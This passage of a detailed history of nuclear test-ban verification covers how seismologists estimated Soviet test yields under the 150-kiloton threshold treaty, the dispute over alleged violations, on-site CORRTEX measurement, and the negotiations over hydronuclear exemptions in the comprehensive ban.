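A magnitude limit would also have been stricter for the Soviets, as in 1960. By formulas published later, magnitude 5.75 corresponds to about 180 kilotons in Nevada but only about 54 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A limit in kilotons was the same for both countries, but each had to work out the other's yields from seismograms. The treaty's protocol was meant to make that easier.

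The protocol required each country to give the boundaries of its weapons test sites and of every geophysically distinct area inside them. It also had to describe the geology, including the porosity of the rock, the depth of the water table and the speed of seismic waves. Seismologists in the other country needed such details to interpret a signal, though Brezhnev had proposed leaving aside what he called "details about water and sand". For each area, the country would also report the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two past tests, which the other side could use for calibration. If it had done only one test in an area, it could supply the second set of data after its next one, so it didn't have to explode a bomb just for calibration. After each future test it would report the coordinates.

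Calibration works as follows. Suppose that a past test of known yield *Y₀* produced magnitude *m₀*. A new test in the same area produces magnitude *m*. Both obey the relation m = a + b log₁₀(Y), so subtracting one from the other and solving for the new yield gives

Y = Y₀ × 10^((m − m₀)/b)

The constant *a*, which differs so much between Nevada and Kazakhstan, cancels out. An error in *b* still affects the estimate, but less so when the yields of the known test and the new test are closer. Suppose the true value of *b* is 0.75 and an analyst uses 0.9. If the known test was 15 kilotons, the analyst will estimate a new test of 150 kilotons at about 102 kilotons. If the known test was 120 kilotons, the estimate will be about 144. The protocol therefore called for calibration tests as close to 150 kilotons as possible, and none below 15.

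The weak point is *Y₀*, because the protocol gave neither country a right to measure it independently. A government that exploded 200 kilotons and reported 150 would have made its later tests in that area look a quarter smaller than they were. The two countries were also to exchange the data only at ratification, which did not happen for another sixteen years. In 1977 Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, told the Senate that the United States could not be absolutely certain whether a Soviet test close to 150 kilotons was within the limit, but that he thought, on the evidence then available, that the Soviets had respected it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977).

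### One threshold and no quotas

The Soviets had proposed two thresholds, with a quota on tests between them. The weapons ministry and the military had pressed for this because they wanted to keep some very large tests. Timerbaev no longer remembered the exact figures, but they had in mind something like one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and progressively smaller ones after that. He and his colleagues on the delegation saw that such a scheme would need complicated and strict monitoring, which their own government would not accept. They also thought a treaty permitting a one-megaton test would be hard to defend in public.

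Quotas are hard to check because a country can set off several explosions at once. Lodal pointed out that the United States had done so a number of times, and concluded that nobody could verify a simple limit on the number of tests. A quota on total seismic magnitude would avoid that problem but would encourage countries to test in soft rock or a cavity. Nixon directed the negotiators to oppose the Soviet scheme. At the summit Brezhnev dropped it and suggested that each side promise to keep its tests to a minimum. The treaty includes that promise but doesn't limit the number of tests.

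A tiered quota would have been hard to monitor, which helped eliminate it and also removed the Defense Department's extra tests above the threshold. But a single limit of 100 or 200 kilotons would have solved the same problem.

### One or two slight breaches a year

Bomb designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so a test planned for just under 150 kilotons may exceed that limit. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. Nixon's directive had set the American maximum at two.

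The allowance for a slight excess dealt with the tester's uncertainty about a test's yield. It did not set how far above 150 kilotons the other country's seismic estimate had to be to count as evidence of a breach. If that estimate could be 300 kilotons for a test of exactly 150, the allowance would not settle a dispute over the test.

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected the Soviets to test right up to the threshold while the Americans cautiously stayed below it. But according to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, after a later review the United States decided to test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields are as likely to come out above the design figure as below it, half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed the limit. The decision also called for measures to make this less likely.

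### Why the limit began on 31 March 1976

The treaty was signed on 3 July 1974 but was not due to take effect for almost 21 months. The delay was deliberate on the American side. Graves wanted 18 months to finish programmes that needed high-yield tests. That timing matches the earliest start date in Nixon's directive, 1 January 1976. Graves obtained extra money for the programmes and considered the work a success overall, despite difficulties.

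The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission had asked for the limit to start in July 1976 at the earliest, and by the summit Kissinger was asking for July too. Gromyko wanted January and argued that a longer delay would weaken the treaty's authority. Kissinger told him that January was "too complicated for us". They eventually chose a date almost exactly halfway between the two. Britain also had reason to prefer a late start because its new Super Antelope warhead needed about two more years of testing.

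The evidence for a similar Soviet motive is weaker. The weapons ministry wanted megaton tests, which suggests that it had some in mind, and the delay left it free to carry them out. But the Soviet negotiators asked for the earlier date. The Americans believed that Moscow had already tested the warheads for its new missiles, which may explain why the Soviets didn't need the delay.

Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and at least 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, although his American total includes one from 1971. He therefore considers the cap a real constraint. Timerbaev believes that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads and had much less need for such tests. The two views are compatible because the cap stopped tests that both countries had been conducting regularly, but only after they had had time to complete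 most of the ones they still wanted.

### Peaceful explosions

The cap also needed a matching rule for civil explosions because a device for digging a canal uses essentially the same technology as a weapon, as the State Department's *PNE Treaty* (1976) explains.

The Soviets had an active programme of peaceful nuclear explosions and did not want to lose it. On 1 July Gromyko offered to invite American observers, but he insisted that his country should remain free to carry out large peaceful explosions even before the two sides agreed on what the observers could do. Kissinger said the Senate would never ratify a treaty with such an obvious loophole. He was much less worried about explosions below the threshold, and told Gromyko that there "we don't care if it is a weapons test". Kissinger estimated that only four Soviet peaceful explosions had exceeded 150 kilotons in the previous three years.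 Timerbaev, citing figures published after the Cold War, put the largest at about 140. If Timerbaev was right, American analysts were already overestimating Soviet yields.

The negotiators left the problem to a separate treaty. Ifft remembers reaching this solution with Timerbaev and an American colleague late one night shortly before the summit, while Timerbaev credits the proposal to the Soviet side. At first the follow-up talks were supposed to explore whether inspectors could tell a large peaceful explosion from a weapons test. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* from September 1974, Kissinger told officials that they might find this impossible but had to make a serious effort because Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed to it.

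The 1976 treaty classified each nuclear explosion by its location, so no one had to judge intent. Each side had declared its weapons test sites, which were Nevada for the United States and Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya for the Soviet Union. An explosion inside one of these sites would count as a weapons test, and one anywhere else would count as peaceful, whatever its real purpose. A government could still learn something about weapons from an explosion it called peaceful, as Timerbaev acknowledged. But it could not test at a higher yield that way, because early in 1976 the Soviets accepted the same limit of 150 kilotons for every individual peaceful explosion. The State Department's *PNE Verification Panel Meeting, March 5, 1976* (1976) describes their acceptance as a major concession.

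Peaceful explosions were harder to monitor than weapons tests, which was a reason to set a lower limit for them. They took place at scattered sites where seismologists had no calibration data, and Kissinger told Gromyko that yield estimates there might vary by a factor of two or three. A memorandum of September 1974, published by the State Department, suggested compensating by limiting contained explosions (those that do not break the surface) to 100 kilotons. The negotiators kept the limit at 150 and instead provided for more information and access. A country had to supply details of every project, whatever its yield. If a group of explosions was to exceed 150 kilotons in total, the other country could send observers with instruments to measure each one. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers could attend if both sides agreed that distant seismographs might not be reliable enough.

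## Could anyone tell whether a test had exceeded 150 kilotons?

From 31 March 1976 both governments observed the cap, but they had not ratified the treaty, so the agreed exchange of data on geology and past yields did not take place. American seismologists could easily detect Soviet tests near the limit, but without an independently measured yield for any of those tests, they could not reliably calibrate their estimates.

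### From seismogram to yield

The analyst starts with the P wave, the compressional wave that reaches a distant station first. In the first few seconds of the recording, the analyst measures the largest swing of the ground from peak to trough (*A*, in nanometres) and the duration of one cycle of the wave at that point (*T*, in seconds). The magnitude at that station is

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

where *C* compensates for the weakening of the wave with distance. Stations disagree, because local rock amplifies the waves at some of them and structures deeper in the Earth focus or scatter them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, individual readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting each station for its usual error brings this down to 0.1 to 0.15, and averaging many stations reduces the error further.

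The analyst then converts the average magnitude to a yield. The US government kept its own constants secret, but the published ones show the problem. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, set the relations for the two main test sites side by side:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Suppose the Soviets explode exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, which is legal. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who has only the Nevada relation will calculate

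Y = 10^((6.08 − 3.92)/0.81) ≈ 470 kilotons

which is three times the limit. With the same relation, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

The United States had already seen the Nevada formula overestimate one of its own tests. In 1965 its Longshot test exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island, but the formula gave 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The Alaskan site, like the Soviet ones, lacks the hot rock that weakens P waves from Nevada.

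### The 1977 correction

Soon after the cap took effect, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that analysts should subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula, but the size of the correction was still undecided.

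One way to find out was to compare P waves with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions both ways. The Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. To make the two methods agree, they had to subtract about 0.35 from the P-wave magnitudes of tests at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 from those at Semipalatinsk. Hot rock also delays P waves, and arrival times published in Soviet bulletins gave a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A third method, based on the mix of frequencies in the signal, gave 0.35, with an error of perhaps 0.1.

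The government chose 0.2. With the published constants, these corrections would have the following effect on the estimate for a Semipalatinsk test of exactly 150 kilotons:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | about 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 130 kilotons |

With the Semipalatinsk value of *b*, 0.75, an error of 0.3 units multiplies or divides the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or 2.5.

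Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel picked a low value so that it would be unlikely to underestimate Soviet yields. This reduced the chance of passing an illegal test as legal, but it made legal tests near the limit look like violations. The panel could reasonably make that choice, but officials who later cited the resulting estimates as evidence of cheating were relying on numbers that the panel had knowingly biased upwards.

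### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, random errors remain. In the 1970s and 1980s officials usually described the uncertainty as a "factor of two". In the convention now used, this means that 95 percent of estimates for a test of 150 kilotons will fall between 75 and 300. (In 1974 the phrase referred to 90 percent of estimates, so the negotiators had accepted a somewhat larger uncertainty than it later implied.)

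A random error in magnitude multiplies the yield estimate by some factor, so the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is ln(2)/1.96, or about 0.35. A test of exactly 150 kilotons has an even chance of being estimated above the limit. A 225-kiloton test would be estimated below 150 kilotons only if the error were at least 1.15 standard deviations in the tester's favour, which happens about one time in eight.

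Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". This does not mean, as it may seem to, that there was a 95 percent chance of a large violation. A 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being estimated at more than 600.

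A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the random error. If it fired four tests of 225 kilotons, the chance that all four estimates would fall below the limit would be about one in 4,000. Repeated tests give no such protection against systematic errors, which affect every test at a site in the same way. If the American correction had been too large and the Soviets had known it, they could have tested above the limit repeatedly with little risk of detection.

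The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of two adequate. They reasoned that they would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests and that one missed violation would bring little military advantage. Barker thought the advantage had grown, because by then most Soviet long-range missile warheads were around 500 kilotons and tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would be useful for them.

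### The case against Moscow

From 1981 until 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, according to van der Vink and Paine. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially above the limit. It treated the 1977 correction as a way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow.

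The foundation's best argument compared tests at the same site. Such tests share the same rock, so analysts can compare their yields without knowing the size of the correction. After 1978 the largest tests in Kazakhstan were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been at 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been at about 300. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviets would have had to spend more than two years testing at no more than about half the permitted yield, which the foundation found hard to believe. It added that new missiles with large warheads gave the Soviets a reason to cheat.

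The increase was real, but there was an innocent explanation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had been similarly small in the two years before the cap took effect. The Soviets had carried out their biggest explosions at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and may have moved their high-yield testing to Kazakhstan around 1978.

The argument about new missiles was weaker. A panel advising the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency considered it in 1985, and its heavily censored report is in the same declassified file as the agency's *Minutes of DIA Scientific Advisory Committee Meeting* (1970). The panel pointed out that the Soviets had flight-tested similar warhead-carrying vehicles in 1973 and 1974, before the cap. They could have used the same warheads, or slightly modified ones, in the newer missiles, so the missiles were not evidence of illegal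 tests.

However, the panel concluded that existing technology did "not provide the precision to determine, in a legalistic manner," whether the Soviets had complied. The censors removed the panel's figure for the uncertainty. The panel also looked for a check that didn't use seismic waves. A bomb buried too shallowly for its yield leaves a crater, so if the bomb's depth were known, the presence or absence of a crater might put a bound on the yield. But the panel judged that scientists understood craters in hard rock too poorly, and that the Soviets could defeat the method by burying their bombs a little deeper.

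The panel wanted the president to know that the United States could not monitor the limit precisely. It also said that precise yields were not critical to national security, partly because a missile's accuracy matters so much against a hardened target.

In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, William Burns, repeated the charge that the Soviets had likely violated the limit. Asked for his reasoning, he told Congress that the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and that the United States could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely," he said. He gave a reason for wanting better measurements but no evidence that the Soviets had exceeded 150 kilotons.

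### What the estimates showed

The Office of Technology Assessment reported calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, their estimates from P waves ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves where possible lowered the average to 150 and the highest estimate to 161. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) concluded that the Soviets had kept to the limit and that it had restrained their weapons development.

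Evernden and Marsh estimated higher yields for the large tests since 1978. Even after a correction of 0.45, their estimates for five of these tests were between about 155 and 195 kilotons, with a mean of about 175. They saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150, so they suspected that the properties of the rock or small errors in the formula explained the high estimates. But they couldn't rule out that the tests had been somewhat over the limit.

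Peter Marshall of the British Ministry of Defence and Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismic array NORSAR studied 96 tests at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviets fired their largest shots after 1976. Their paper, *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), combined two measurements of P waves with one of Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid the rock beneath it. Relative to the Lg waves, the P waves were about 0.15 magnitude units stronger from the south-west of the area than from the north-east. By their formulas, that difference could change a yield estimate by almost half, so even one test area could need more than one correction.

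For the absolute scale they depended on a single explosion, which the Soviets had used in January 1965 to dig a reservoir. Soviet publications implied that the radius of such a crater, in metres, was 51 × Y^(1/3.4). The actual radius was 204 metres, four times 51, so the yield was 4^3.4, or 111 kilotons. This gave them the formula

m(Lg) = 4.12 + 0.9 log₁₀(Y)

One of the largest tests conducted while the cap applied, on 18 August 1979, had an Lg magnitude of 6.126, which gives a yield of about 170 kilotons. Any percentage error in the yield assumed for the reservoir explosion carries over to every other estimate. If that explosion was really 100 kilotons, the 1979 test was about 153 kilotons.

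The largest estimates are also a poor guide to compliance because random error is most likely to have inflated them. Suppose a country fires 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, and 95 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 220 kilotons, even though every test was legal.

For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment preferred to examine the pattern across all tests. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the cap. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts used the same method. Statistical studies at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found a pattern consistent with a Soviet limit of 150 kilotons.

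Later evidence has supported the larger corrections. Ringdal (1989) compared Lg magnitudes with yields published by Soviet scientists and found that the magnitudes could give very accurate yield estimates. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, re-analysed Soviet tests using a fixed set of stations. Their new relation between magnitude and yield closely fitted the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

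The evidence is strong enough to reject the charge that the Soviets regularly tested at 300 kilotons. Whether a few tests reached 160 or 175 kilotons is still unknown. The slight-breach understanding might have covered some such tests, but it applied only to accidents, and seismograms cannot show what yield the designers intended. Anyone without access to the American records faces the same uncertainty about American tests.

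### Better seismology

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated how much the uncertainty could shrink. For large explosions, the error factors at 95 percent confidence were:

| Method | Error factor |
|---|---|
| Seismic estimates as officials commonly described them | 2 |
| Several types of wave, uncalibrated Soviet site | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Several types of wave, calibrated site | 1.3 |
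| Cable beside the explosion (CORRTEX) | 1.3 |
| Chemical analysis of radioactive debris | 1.1 |

Using several types of wave reduces random error because the errors in each type are largely independent. If *n* methods each have an error factor *K*, averaging them gives an error factor of K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, so the office also recommended calibration with explosions of known yield. It expected less accuracy for small tests. Below about 50 kilotons, distant stations might miss the weaker waves, and below 10 kilotons even small variations in the rock could matter.

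The improvement would make violations much harder to hide. If the errors are random, the chance that an illegal test will read below 150 kilotons is roughly:

| Actual yield | Error factor 2 | Error factor 1.5 | Error factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 kilotons | 33% | 23% | 12% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| 225 kilotons | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet yields at the test site, preferably with a technique called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes and short-circuits more and more of the cable. Electronics on the surface send pulses down the cable and time their return to measure the remaining length, which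 gives the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. For the first few milliseconds, in the types of rock that the Americans knew, its radius *R* in metres approximately follows

R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t/Y^(1/3))^0.475

where *t* is the time in milliseconds. After 1.5 milliseconds the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled about 18.3 metres, and that from a 200-kiloton explosion about 19.3. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable, hundreds of metres underground, therefore shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The holes need a precise survey.

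The formula works only for part of the shock wave's expansion. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, analysts who used too long a stretch of the recording got yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A shorter stretch, chosen from experience, gave an average of 60. The shape of the container also affects the estimate, because a bomb at one end of a long canister does not send out a spherical shock wave. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which this changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

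American officials expected CORRTEX to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. They based this estimate on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole. CORRTEX and seismology both infer the yield from the motion of the ground and require knowledge of the rock, although officials described only CORRTEX as a direct measurement. CORRTEX had the advantage of measuring the motion before the wave had travelled through thousands of kilometres of unfamiliar Earth.

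### The joint experiments of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiments, each country let the other measure a test on its territory. The first took place in Nevada, where several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported that the CORRTEX cables had given readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test had conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator said it had been clearly below. The Soviet news agency TASS said Soviet instruments far from the site had put the yield at 140 kilotons, as planned.

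A true yield of 140 kilotons is well within a factor of 1.3 of 163, so the readings did not show that CORRTEX had failed. But they showed that on-site measurement, too, could make a legal test look like a violation.

The second experiment was at Shagan River on 14 September 1988. Ringdal and Marshall estimated its yield at 113 to 117 kilotons from distant recordings, and Sykes and a colleague separately got 115 to 122. Outside scientists could not compare these estimates with the on-site measurements, which the US government refused to publish. It also withheld the yields of five earlier Soviet tests, which Moscow had supplied in June 1988 as part of the data exchange agreed in 1974. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets had permitted publication.

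### Was the cable necessary?

Advocates of close-in measurement had a good argument. The 1974 protocol relied on self-reported yields, and the Heritage Foundation warned that the Soviets could falsify theirs. A foreign cable at the test site could rule that out, which better seismic recordings from abroad could not. The Defense Intelligence Agency's panel likewise saw independently verified calibration explosions as the way to improve accuracy. The British government also supported the effort. In June 1986, a minister told Parliament that the government regretted the lack of a Soviet response to American proposals on verifying yields (Hansard, 1986).

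Critics replied that the Americans needed the cable for a few calibration tests at most. Once they had calibrated the site, seismographs would be about as accurate, and foreign technicians would not have to attend later tests. CORRTEX also could not catch secret tests, because the tester had to announce the explosion and help prepare the measurement, so it could do little to help verify a complete ban.

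Some officials regarded that as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that government opponents of further limits reasoned that the more time the two sides spent on a technique irrelevant to a full ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. Van der Vink and Paine add that in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while officials complained that seismologists lacked Soviet data.

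Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed seismic stations around the Soviet test site and sued for release of the withheld yields. But Gaffney's account is hard to dismiss as partisan, and it is consistent with the rejection of the stations. The Heritage Foundation opposed ratifying the treaty even if Moscow accepted effective verification, because it wanted the United States to test larger weapons.

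Supporters of a full ban had reasons to delay ratification too. Carter withdrew the 1974 treaty from the Senate because he wanted to negotiate a full ban instead, and his administration feared that opponents would attach conditions to any vote on the cap. The long delay is therefore not evidence that seismology was inadequate.

The technical and political explanations are compatible, because close-in measurements could remove a real systematic error and also gave opponents of a full ban something else to negotiate about. The Soviets' willingness to allow these measurements is some evidence of past compliance. As the Office of Technology Assessment observed, calibrating a site improves estimates of old tests as well as new ones, so a government that had been cheating would have had good reason to refuse.

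### Triggers below the threshold

The protocol completed in 1990 kept the threshold at 150 kilotons but set requirements for much smaller tests. A planned yield above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of the threshold, triggered inspection, and one above 50 kilotons, a third of the threshold, triggered on-site measurement of the yield.

If measurement had begun only at 150 kilotons, a country could have avoided it by declaring a planned yield of 145 and then exploding 200. To avoid measurement under the protocol, it would have had to declare 50 or less, and distant seismographs could expose a lie that large. Even with an error factor of two, a test of 150 kilotons has only about one chance in 1,000 of being estimated at 50 or below. Remote estimates could not reliably distinguish 150 kilotons from 175, but they were good enough to check whether a country was evading its duty to allow measurement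 by cable.

The 50-kiloton trigger also matched the yield above which American officials claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and the Reagan administration had proposed using it at all tests above that yield. This suggests that monitoring capability influenced the trigger. The 150-kiloton threshold, however, had been set 16 years earlier, and the protocol improved its enforcement without changing it.

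Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada and kept to the same limit, agreed that the new measures could apply to its tests, according to Hansard (1990). The Senate voted unanimously on 25 September 1990 to consent to ratification. The Bush administration said it wanted a period of experience with the treaties before it would consider further limits, but did not specify how long.

By then the two countries had carried out about 500 underground explosions in the 14 years since the cap took effect. For the first 12 of those years, they did not exchange the agreed data. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty and its new protocol came into force, so the United States never used its new measurement rights on a Soviet explosion.

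## Why did the comprehensive ban settle on zero?

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting the complete test ban that Kennedy had failed to get. His officials told him early on that the United States could not fully verify one. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, a review by several agencies that year, American monitors could verify a ban "only above certain yield thresholds". Censors have removed the figures, but the threshold was very low for tests at the usual Soviet sites. It would be higher if the Soviets tested in earthquake zones or remote parts of the ocean and tried to hide the tests.

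The working group considered dealing with the gap by defining a nuclear test as an event above a certain yield, so that neither side would gain by cheating below it. But the group warned that with a larger yield the treaty "should clearly be labeled a threshold ban", and that continued testing would make it less useful for discouraging other countries from building nuclear weapons. It also thought a complete ban might deter the Soviets even from tests that American instruments could not detect, because Moscow would not know exactly what those instruments could detect and an informant might reveal a secret test.

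Over the next two years, American officials came to worry less about verifying Soviet compliance than about the reliability of the American stockpile, according to Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the defense secretary in March 1977 that a comprehensive ban was not in the country's interest at that time, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). In a separate paper, the Department of Defense asked which low-yield experiments would preserve confidence in the stockpile and keep weapon designers in practice.

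Carter planned to exempt very small experiments from the ban. In 1978, Brzezinski recorded in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* that the president would propose a three-year treaty permitting "routine scientific experiments" with yields below 100 pounds of TNT, and Carter wrote "ok" on the draft. That limit, about 45 kilograms, was roughly 20,000 times smaller than the 1 kiloton that the Office of Technology Assessment later gave as the identification limit for a network outside the Soviet Union. Carter's officials chose the figure for the sake of the laboratories, and no remote instrument could have checked compliance with it. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.

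### Hydronuclear experiments

The experiments at issue became known as hydronuclear experiments. Scientists set off chemical explosives around nuclear material, as in a weapon, but alter the device so that any chain reaction releases very little energy. "Hydro" refers to how the material flows like a fluid under the pressure. Cochran and Paine (1995) pointed out in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* that no internationally accepted definition exists, but the yield is typically no more than a few pounds of TNT.

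Weapons laboratories valued these experiments mainly as a check on safety. Under an American rule, if an accident sets off a warhead's chemical explosive at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must be less than one in a million. Designers could calculate whether a warhead met this standard, but the calculations were difficult, so they liked to confirm them by experiment. The experiments also gave them results to compare with their computer models and kept skilled staff employed. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had carried out many such experiments during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which set a precedent for not counting them as tests.

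Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and wanted a complete ban, thought the experiments added little to what the United States could learn by taking warheads apart and inspecting them. They worried more about what other countries might learn from the experiments.

### Five governments and their exemptions

The United States, Russia and France had suspended testing by the end of 1992. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where any member can block agreement. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) discussed in private which small experiments they would still allow themselves. According to Cochran and Paine, the five states hoped to agree on a list of "activities not prohibited", which the chairman would read into the record as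 the authoritative interpretation of the treaty. If other governments objected when he read it out, the list would not bind them.

The Clinton administration had already debated a treaty with a threshold of 1 kiloton, which roughly matched what seismologists could identify from outside a country if nobody tried to hide the explosion. It rejected that limit in 1993. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that the administration then defined "zero" as any yield up to four pounds, a number it took from the warhead safety rule and presented as a margin for error instead of a threshold.

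The other nuclear powers wanted a higher limit. The talks were confidential, so the figures below come from accounts by Johnson, by Cochran and Paine, by the Acronym Institute (*Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996) and by the White House (*Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy*, 1995), and they do not always match.

| State | Yield it wanted to exempt, according to Johnson | Other figures |
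|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms; in 1995 the Pentagon pressed for 500 tons | Some senior officials favoured 300 tons (Cochran and Paine) |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms | 40 to 50 kilograms (Acronym Institute) |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons | "Tens of tons" (White House) |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | 100 to 200 tons (Cochran and Paine) |
| China | Officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | Hundreds of tons (Acronym Institute) |

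Johnson reported on the talks for the group that became the Acronym Institute, so her agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Still, all the accounts put the American and British figures in pounds or kilograms and the others in tons. The largest figure in the table is nearly 280,000 times the smallest.

The differences partly reflected how much each country could learn from a small experiment. Other governments suspected that American scientists, with their advanced computers and long test records, could get useful design information from a four-pound experiment. China was less able to predict a weapon's full performance from low-yield data, and reportedly wanted a high threshold for that reason, if there had to be one. A uniform limit would therefore have affected countries unequally, much as a uniform seismic magnitude limit would have in 1960 and 1974.

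Britain and France also asked for occasional full tests to check the safety of their weapons. Britain wanted them allowed in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years. Both argued that they had fewer types of warhead than the Americans and Russians and could not simply retire one that became unreliable. Nobody else supported them. The other nuclear powers shared the worry that a government could use a safety test to improve its weapons, since outsiders could not tell the difference. India and Pakistan replied that a country with unsafe warheads should get rid of them. Britain and France withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995, just before an international conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

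### China's peaceful explosions

China instead proposed to ban every weapon test that released any nuclear energy, while permitting nuclear explosions for civil engineering and mining. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person should not give up a potentially useful technology forever. China had never carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had promised countries without nuclear weapons any benefits of such explosions.

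Almost every other government objected that nobody could make sure a peaceful explosion had no military value. American officials had reached the same conclusion in 1977, when they studied safeguards such as international warehouses for the explosives and measurements at the site. They found that none would give adequate assurance that the country conducting the explosion had learned nothing about weapons. The 1976 treaty had avoided this problem by putting the same 150-kiloton cap on peaceful explosions and weapon tests. But a country could use any permitted peaceful explosion to get around a complete ban on weapon tests, so the difficulty of monitoring was a reason to ban peaceful explosions too.

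China eventually accepted a compromise. The treaty bans peaceful explosions, but the first review conference, ten years after entry into force, may consider permitting them if any member asks. It can recommend this only by consensus, and the members would then have to amend the treaty.

### From four pounds to zero

For much of 1994, several states without nuclear weapons were prepared to ignore hydronuclear experiments at very low yields if the five nuclear powers could agree among themselves. These states wanted the test ban finished before April 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it. Under that treaty they had given up nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers had promised to work towards disarmament. They had sought a test ban longer than any other part of that promise, and they feared losing their leverage once the extension was settled.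 But France wanted to wait for its presidential election in May 1995, and China wanted to go on testing, so the five could not agree in time. Johnson thinks the five then lost whatever chance they had of getting other countries to accept a low threshold.

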